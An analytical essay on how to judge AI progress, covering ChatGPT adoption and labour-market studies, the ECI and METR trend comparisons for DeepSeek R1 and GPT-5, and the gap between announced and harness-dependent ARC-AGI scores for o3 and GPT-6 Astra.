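Estimates of ChatGPT's early user numbers differ. The Khaleej Times article reports that it had more than 30 million users after two months, according to two people with knowledge of the figures, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million in January. Even the lower figure means ChatGPT grew much faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million.

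Later figures count weekly ChatGPT users, a stricter measure than sign-ups. Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT* gives 700 million for 2025, and Stellar Moments' *ChatGPT's Next Act* (2026), a podcast summary, gives 900 million for March 2026. By then OpenAI had replaced the original model many times, so these figures reflect the whole product line more than the 2022 release.

Firms adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The Bureau later changed the question. Over eight months in which the wording stayed the same, the share rose from 18% to 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Some of the difference between 3.7% and 18% may come from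 the change in wording, so only the rise from 18% to 22% is a clean measure of growth. The survey counts firms, most of which are small, so it does not show what share of workers use AI.

### The gap for young workers

The most discussed evidence that chatbots have changed outcomes concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up.

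Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed occupation groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore have 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Most of it comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

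The three economists say they have not shown that AI is the cause. Their best evidence for it is that young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace a task, not where they use it for help. But the most exposed occupations also employ more graduates. Adjusting for this halves the difference between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. These data cannot show whether something else hurt graduate jobs or AI is best at the knowledge that universities teach.

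A more serious problem is that the gap nearly disappears in a large national survey. For 2022 to 2024, the survey shows a difference of about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The economists' summary of their paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, attributes part of this discrepancy to recent revisions of the survey's population weights. The firms in the payroll data are also larger than average, so their hiring may not be typical.

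### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that much of the decline comes from working from home, which makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning. Most occupations exposed to AI also suit remote work. Rankings of occupations by these two traits have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order, so a study that measures only one trait can attribute the other's effect to it.

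They tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered AI and remote work separately, occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either one than the occupations they were compared with had a predicted fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

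The timing helps their case. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter article on the paper, notes that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University (2026) describes a separate study by the economist Joshua Mask that found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work and no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

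Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the remote-work test on their payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. In their main comparison, adjusting for remote work reduced the 18-point difference only to 15 points. They also found the pattern in jobs that people can rarely do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. This weakens the remote-work explanation, though Lambert and Schindler never claim that AI has no effect. Remote work probably explains part of the gap, but estimates of how much differ widely between the two datasets.

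### Studies of people who use AI

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers directly about their use of AI, which exposure measures can only estimate. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the economists found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for heavy users and early-career jobs.

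This is the strongest evidence against large early effects because it measures use directly. But it covers only the first two years, and comparing people who already have jobs misses anyone firms decided not to hire. Humlum and Vestergaard also compared whole workplaces, which should partly capture any drop in hiring.

A study of 21,000 American firms found instead that those that spent most on AI increased entry-level employment by 12% in the two years after adopting it, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Like the researchers who adopted AlphaFold, these firms may have been unusual to begin with, since a growing firm can more easily afford both AI and new staff.

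Unemployment figures do not settle the question. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees. The institute takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause, because those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed occupations with few graduates had also lost young workers. Employ America adds that recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years before firms widely adopted chatbots.

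As of October 2026, the grade "durable improvement" fits better than "transformative across the economy", which none of this evidence comes close to justifying. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT's successors, although the Danish workers' reports of higher productivity are a weak form of the published measure that "durable improvement" requires. Some fields, most likely programming, may already have passed the test for the next grade.

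### What could have revealed it within weeks

On 30 November 2022, a careful reader could have known that ChatGPT was free, that its model was barely new, and that it gave noticeably better answers than its predecessor. Those facts might have justified estimating a 10% or 20% chance of durable improvement. Better evidence soon came from users' behaviour.

A million people signed up for ChatGPT in five days. Sign-ups show curiosity, which requires no commitment. Repeat use is more informative, and figures from late January allow a rough estimate of it. ChatGPT was then receiving about 5 million visits a day from some 30 million users. If each user had visited only once in the two months since release, the average would have been about half a million visits a day. People were evidently coming back, even though the service kept breaking down because OpenAI had run out of computing capacity.

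OpenAI next gauged willingness to pay, using a Google Form to help set its price of $20 a month, according to Lenny's Newsletter. Filling in a form doesn't commit anyone to paying, so the number of people who went on to pay, and who renewed after a month or two, would have been much better evidence.

Many products become popular quickly and then fade. There appears to be no reliable count of them, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 free consumer products last, and that 18 of those 20 get a rush of sign-ups, as do 98 of the 980 that fade. About five in six products with a rush of sign-ups will then fade. Now suppose that users keep returning after two months to 16 of the 18 that last and 15 of the 98 that fade. A product whose users keep returning then has about an even chance of lasting. If many users also pay for 13 of those 16 and 3 of those 15, a product they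 pay for has about an 80% chance. OpenAI's staff therefore had reason to expect the first week's excitement to die down, but they had much less reason by February 2023.

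## DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5: measuring a release against the trend

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and let anyone download it. A week later shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%, a record one-day loss of market value for a single company. On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5. Commentators soon largely agreed that it was a disappointment and that AI progress was stalling. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes this consensus and disputes it.

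Step size measures how far a release is from the earlier trend, in months of progress. On the broadest available index, GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend for leading models, and R1 was about two months behind it. These results don't support the investors who treated R1 as far ahead of the trend or the commentators who treated GPT-5 as far behind it.

### An index built from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a trend because leading models reach nearly full marks within one to three years, and their scores then stop rising. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so Epoch can place models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

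Epoch AI gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula for the score a model should get is

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 145 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73% and one at 155 should score 88%. Models above about 165 should all score 98% or more, so comparing them requires a harder benchmark. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results at once.

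The units are arbitrary, with the scale set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Some come from developers, who may report only their best ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. Neither helps if a developer has tuned a model to do well on the benchmarks themselves. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper on the method, though Epoch AI owns the index.

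Scores also change when new results come in. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, scored 144.3 in an early edition and 147.1 in the September 2026 edition. That 2.8-point revision equals more than two months of progress.

### GPT-5's step size

The calculation takes four steps: fit the earlier trend, predict the score for the release date, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and divide by the trend's slope. With a slope in points per year,

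step size in months = 12 × (actual score − predicted score) / slope.

The simplest way to measure a release against the trend is to project forward from one earlier model. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. GPT-5 came out 113 days (0.31 years) after o3. At that rate, the score would rise 4.6 points, from o3's 147.1 to 151.7. GPT-5 scored 150.0, which is 1.7 points below the trend, or about 1.4 months behind it (12 × 1.7 / 15 ≈ 1.4).

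However, o3 was more than a point above the trend, which makes the next model look worse by comparison. A line through several earlier models is less sensitive to one unusually good or bad release. Five reasoning models had led the index before GPT-5. A least-squares line through their scores rises 14.4 points a year and predicts a score of 150.5 for GPT-5, which puts GPT-5 about two weeks behind the trend.

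The table shows the same calculation with other baselines and for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. All scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition.

| Release | Baseline | Points a year | Predicted | Actual | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | o3, April 2025 | 15 | 151.7 | 150.0 | 1.4 months behind |
| GPT-5 | o1, December 2024 | 15 | 152.2 | 150.0 | 1.8 months behind |
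| GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 15 | 147.0 | 150.0 | 2.4 months ahead |
| GPT-5 | Line through five earlier leaders | 14.4 | 150.5 | 150.0 | 0.4 months behind |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 6 | 140.6 | 150.0 | 19 months ahead |
| o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 6 | 131.4 | 135.8 | 9 months ahead |
| o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 15 | 133.4 | 135.8 | 2 months ahead |
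| o1-preview | Line through later reasoning models | 14 | 137.3 | 135.8 | 1 month behind |

The choice of slope matters most for o1-preview. A lower slope lowers the predicted score and makes each point above it equal to more months of progress. The rate of 6 points a year is Epoch AI's estimate for models that don't reason at length. Nobody could have measured the faster rate in September 2024, so "several months ahead" was the reasonable conclusion. It was also a useful warning, because the trend was about to steepen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and then progress two to three times as fast.

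That acceleration may be limited to certain kinds of tasks. Epoch AI found it in three measures that focus on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and labs can therefore train models by trial and error. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts each, showed no acceleration, but it covers only about a year of earlier models.

For GPT-5, most reasonable baselines give a step of less than two months in either direction. Epoch AI's own line gives 150.1 for that date, with a 90% range for a new leading model of 147.4 to 153.5. A release would have to be two or three months off the trend to look unusual. (That line has the benefit of hindsight, since it includes GPT-5 and the models that followed.)

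### METR's time horizon

Nobody could have done this calculation on 7 August 2025, because the current scale uses GPT-5 as one of its fixed points. But readers did have another measure, the time horizon, which METR had introduced earlier that year. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time, rather than how long the model can work.

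METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. Time horizons grow exponentially, so the calculation uses doublings instead of points. METR estimated at the time that they doubled every seven months. In the 3.7 months between the two releases, the horizon should have grown by a factor of 2^(3.7/7), or 1.44, to 2 hours 13 minutes. GPT-5 was about nine days ahead of the trend.

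Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend" in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, judged the model's results from METR and on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, to be very much in line with the trend. But he noted that it did no better than xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. So within days of the release, a careful reader could have concluded that GPT-5 was a normal step forward.

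The data are far too imprecise to support a figure of nine days. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 1 hour to 4.5 hours, according to a comment in a LessWrong thread by the user tdko. With a doubling every seven months, that range runs from eight months behind the trend to seven months ahead. The comparison with o3 is probably somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because both models attempted the same tasks and some of the errors cancel out. OpenAI's next model on METR's list had an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a similarly wide interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR described that model as on trend, in a post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve.

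The tasks also change. When METR (2026) revised the test, it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. Even the larger set has too few long tasks for the strongest models of 2026, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. For those models, the time horizon is little more than a lower bound, so it can no longer show whether a new release is ahead of the trend.

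The two measures agree well on GPT-5. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. GPT-5's lead of 2.9 points over o3 should have lengthened the horizon by half, from o3's 92 minutes to 138, and METR measured 137. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures depend heavily on programming and a model trained hard on programming would do well on both.

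### Why an on-trend model disappointed

Futurism reported that in February 2025 Altman promised a leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the ECI this was roughly true. The edition that includes older models puts InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, at 104.6, GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0. Those are gains of 21 and 24 points, though InstructGPT was tested on so few of the benchmarks that its true value could be anywhere from 80 to 112. Epoch AI also found dramatic gains in both generations on individual benchmarks.

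Most people were comparing GPT-5 with models more recent than GPT-4. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, so anyone who had been using them had already seen most of the improvement. Someone who had last used a chatbot in 2023 would have found GPT-5 about 19 months ahead of the old trend. A regular user of o3 saw four months of ordinary progress, although the name GPT-5 had led people to expect more.

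OpenAI had also put other goals ahead of the highest possible score. A source in the Transformer article noted that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times more computation in initial training than the model before, and that GPT-5 did not. Altman said the company had mainly pushed for usefulness and affordability. Futurism reports that running one benchmark cost Kapoor's team $30 with GPT-5 and $400 with Anthropic's Opus 4.1, which scored higher. The reviewer at Understanding AI found GPT-5 the most capable model he had used, but not the breakthrough people expected from its name. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argues that price and product now matter alongside raw performance.

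Later releases are a fair test of the claim that progress had stalled. If top scores had risen 15 points a year from GPT-5's score, the best model on 9 June 2026 would have scored 162.6. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5. Epoch AI had estimated that rate from data ending in December 2025, so this was close to a real forecast. If progress had stalled in August 2025, leading models would have been about 10 months behind the trend by June 2026.

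As of October 2026, GPT-5 merits the grade "durable improvement". It brought reasoning models to many ChatGPT users who had never chosen one, and OpenAI has continued to build on it.

### R1's capability

R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI when the trend for leading models stood at 142.3, which put it 2.2 months behind. OpenAI's o1, released five weeks earlier, scored 142.7 and stayed at the top of the index for just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. R1 therefore never led, and anyone who compared the two models' published results in January could have seen that it was at best about level with o1.

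R1 looks more impressive against other baselines. It scored 6.6 points more than V3, the model that DeepSeek had released 25 days earlier and then trained further to make R1. It was also unusually close to the frontier for a Chinese model. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the smallest gap was four months. R1 probably set that minimum, since it beat OpenAI's o1-preview about four months after that model's release. Investors had good reason to be surprised that a Chinese company was so close, but that doesn't mean R1 advanced what AI could do.

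### What the $6 million covered

DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.58 million drew more attention than any other number. It came from the V3 paper, which had been public for about a month when Nvidia's shares fell, and it covered only that model's training. Bank of America called the figure misleading because it left out research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

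In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted the cost figure for the sake of argument and claimed that it was on trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a fourfold saving would have been normal. He also judged V3 to be somewhat worse than Sonnet, by the equivalent of a factor of two in cost, which brought the normal saving to eightfold.

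Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper. With costs falling fourfold a year, that is about three months behind the eightfold saving he considered normal, which supports his conclusion. But the eightfold figure includes a factor of two for Sonnet being the better model, and the ECI casts doubt on that adjustment. V3 scored 133.1, above the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) and just below its October 2024 update (134.3). If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the expected saving was only fourfold, and V3 was nearly three months ahead of the trend. Amodei would answer that Sonnet was much better at real-world programming, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

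The fourfold rate, which Amodei called a guess, is the weakest part of the argument. A 2020 paper by his team had estimated the gain from better algorithms at 1.68-fold a year, without counting hardware or other efficiencies. At that rate, the same figures would put V3 roughly one to two years ahead of the trend. The true rate was very likely higher than 1.68, but readers in January 2025 had no firm number. Amodei also had a stake in the outcome, since DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Still, he credited V3 with real engineering innovations and considered it more important than R1.

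Amodei's objection to the fall in Nvidia's shares does not depend on the exact rate. Investors seem to have reasoned that cheaper training meant laboratories would need fewer chips. Amodei replied that laboratories spend any saving on training better models, because better models are worth so much to them. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, which would make the company poor evidence that demand for chips will fall.

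By late January, a careful reader could have been confident that R1 was a good reasoning model, because anyone could download and test it. They should have been much less confident about its cost, and they had almost no basis for expecting demand for chips to fall.

### What the open weights changed

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and described how it had trained them. Amodei played this down because he thought reasoning training was at an early stage where a small amount of money bought large gains, so several companies could produce a model like R1 for now. Critics replied that he had left out R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. Some researchers considered that result more important than R1.

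DeepSeek used R1's answers to train Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller model that Meta had already released. This raised the model's score on the early edition of the ECI from 127.5 to 136.4, equal to about seven months of progress at the recent pace. Anyone could then run the retrained model without paying DeepSeek. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored about the same as R1.

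Open models have stayed fairly close to closed ones since then. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months, so the gap in months depends a lot on how it is calculated. It is hard to tell how much R1 helped open models keep up, because Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies were also building them and might have caught up without it.

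R1 gets "durable improvement" as of October 2026, the same grade as GPT-5, because DeepSeek is still releasing successors and the models that anyone can download have become much better. R1's grade is less certain than GPT-5's because many other companies contributed to that progress.

### Jumps worth a century

Steps of a few months are tiny compared with some in the history of technology. AI Impacts searched for the largest in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), measuring each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. An invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of at least 10 years moderate and one of at least 100 years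 large. It called a jump "robust" if it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They found 88 jumps equal to at least 10 years of earlier progress, 39 of them large. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. The first transatlantic telegraph cable increased message speed by about 2,000 years' worth of earlier progress, and nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth.

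About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, robust jump, but this is not a base rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, only 1.4% of new data points on an average trend were large, robust jumps.

The results also depend on the shape of the assumed trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if warships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a curve that allowed the growth rate to rise. The choice of measure matters too. Of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 13 had a jump of at least 10 years. Of six trends closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day, only two had a jump that large. Nuclear weapons were not clearly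 an advance in explosive power per dollar. A benchmark score is more like a feature than a purpose, so a large jump in a score should count for less than the same jump in cost or output.

Few AI releases could meet these definitions. Ten years at 15 ECI points a year would be 150 points, more than the distance between the weakest and strongest models in the index. AI Impacts found no 10-year jump in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none for AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. That contest had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

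### Abilities and thresholds that a trend can hide

AlexNet shows that an advance can transform a field without a historic jump in its scores, because it persuaded most computer vision researchers to switch to neural networks. ChatGPT had a step size of roughly zero but reached hundreds of millions of people. The trend didn't measure what mattered most, which was that others could extend AlexNet's method and that ChatGPT was easy to use.

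An index can also rise steadily while a particular ability appears suddenly. On a mock version of the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, GPT-4 scored 1% in 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% in June 2024. Then o1-preview scored 31% that September, o1 scored 73% in December, and GPT-5 later reached 91%. The ECI rose by only about 13 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. For someone who wanted a model to solve such problems, a useless tool became a good one in six months. An ability that no benchmark yet tests won't show up in the index at all.

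Usefulness often has a threshold too. If a clerk takes 30 minutes to fill in a form, an AI system could do it instead, but she would need 12 minutes to check the result and would have to redo the form herself if it was wrong. With a success rate of p, each form would take her 12 + 30 × (1 − p) minutes on average, so the system saves time only if p is above 40%. A new model that raises p from 38% to 43% makes the tool worth using, even if its step size is zero. In another office, where checking takes 25 minutes, the threshold is 83%, so the new model still wouldn't save time.

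## ARC-AGI scores: what a record on a benchmark shows

OpenAI has twice announced a record on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In December 2024 its model o3 scored 87.5% on the first version, on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third version. The organisation that owns the tests confirmed both scores. But the o3 model available to customers four months after the first announcement scored 53%, and Astra scored 62.7% when the organisation ran it in its own harness.

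### Puzzles meant to defeat memorisation

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, one pair shows a red square at the left of the top row becoming a full red row. Another shows the same change with a blue square in the middle row, so the rule can't be "fill the top row". A new grid with a green square at the left of the bottom row should then get a full green bottom row. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 × 30 squares, and people need about 30 seconds for each task, according to the test owners' paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

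Every ARC-AGI task has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) adds that the tasks need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as counting and the persistence of objects. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill rather than how many skills it already has.

ARC-AGI scores may partly reflect how well a model perceives the grids. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, anokas doubled every row and column of some grids. The small reasoning model o1-mini then failed a task it had solved at the original size, although the rule was the same. Models read the grids as long strings of digits, so some of their failures may come from misreading the grid rather than from poor reasoning.

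The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, publishes some tasks for anyone to download and keeps two other sets hidden. It tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set, which requires sending the tasks to the companies' servers. The companies agree not to keep the tasks, but the foundation accepts that some may leak over time. It uses the private set for a prize competition, and very few people have access to it. AI laboratories are among the foundation's donors, but it says donors get no access to hidden tasks and no say over results.

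### o3's record and the o3 that people could use

Both of o3's scores on the semi-private tasks came from the same model with different amounts of computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 75.7% with 6 samples (runs at the problem) per task, at about $26 a task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at about $4,560. The extra 12 or so correct answers cost roughly $38,000 each. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task.

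Those prices are later estimates. OpenAI had not disclosed the cost of the larger run on the day of the announcement, but readers could estimate it roughly. Willison (2024) noted that the smaller run had cost $6,677 for 400 public tasks, or about $17 each, and that the larger one used about 172 times as much computing. Multiplying $17 by 172 gives about $2,900 a task.

OpenAI also said it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. Those tasks exist for training, so this broke no rule. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

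OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) reports a score of 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, on which ordinary people average 60%. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the earlier preview. It had less computing available and no direct training on ARC tasks, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat.

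At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were right. Answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first, so 82% overstates the model's accuracy. Counting the missing answers as failures gives 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

The released version of o3 also scored lower than announced on the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% in December 2024, but Epoch AI, which built the test, measured about 10% for the released version. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested, which could explain part of the gap.

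In December 2024, a careful reader could have been confident that a machine could solve most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a price almost nobody would pay. The reader had much less reason to expect the product to perform as well.

### From $4,560 to 52 cents

The high price did not last. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 a task, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, which is about 8,800 times cheaper than o3's record run and a tenth of what the foundation paid people. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose almost as fast. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with 37.6% at $2.20 a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 95.0% for Astra.

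Some of this improvement probably came from practice. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", colour codes that ARC tasks use but that the prompt had not mentioned. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a laboratory could train for such a test without seeing the hidden tasks. A model writes new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the laboratory trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Millions of such puzzles could cover most of what the hidden set contains. Readers cannot tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from this kind of practice and how much from better general reasoning.

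As of October 2026, o3 is graded a "durable improvement" because its successors are widely used and the problems it was known for solving now cost far less to solve.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private, according to *Schema* (2026). The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and has a few controls, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels count more toward the score.

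The score depends on how many moves the player makes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each completed level:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1.

If the human baseline is 20 moves, an AI that takes 40 scores 25% and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score. Squaring the ratio of human moves to AI moves makes progress look sudden, because a model that finishes every level in three times as many moves as the human baseline scores only 11%, but would score 100% if it cut out the extra moves.

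The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that some people finished each game. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. Accounts of the human baseline differ. In March, The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize, in its account of the Astra test, described it as the median of those who completed the level. If the second-best player needed 20 moves and the median player 30, a model that took 30 would score 44% against the second-best player and 100% against the median.

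Every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Alberto pointed out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month.

### One model, two harnesses

On 3 September 2026 the foundation published twelve results for Astra on the semi-private games. These eight are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest $1,000.

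| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

From one move to the next, the Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses a long conversation into a summary. Using the Standard harness is a little like handing a chess game to a new player after every move, along with a page of notes. The new player can continue but has to work out much of the position again, which also explains why the Standard harness's weaker results cost more.

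In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it.

Only 62.7% is comparable with the earlier records of 7.8% and 30.2%, because those models also used the Standard harness. OpenAI nevertheless put 99.9% in the same row as those records in its launch table, and a footnote disclosed only that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched comparison. The comparable scores still show an eightfold rise over Sol and a doubling over Opus 5 within about two months. Readers could have known this on launch day, because the foundation published both results together and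 Willison reported both.

### Should a provider's tools count?

The best reason to count scores achieved with these tools is that people use models with the tools switched on. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and sells them that way, so a test that deletes the reasoning doesn't measure the product customers use. OpenAI also says the settings do not target ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW says it relies on documented features that any developer can call. A rival can't run its own model on OpenAI's service, but it can offer similar features. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists a Provider Adapter result for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

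The argument against allowing harnesses is that a score can reflect the intelligence of the people who designed the harness. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had hand-built a harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The foundation also wants every company tested under the same conditions, and thinks a truly general system should need only its own notes.

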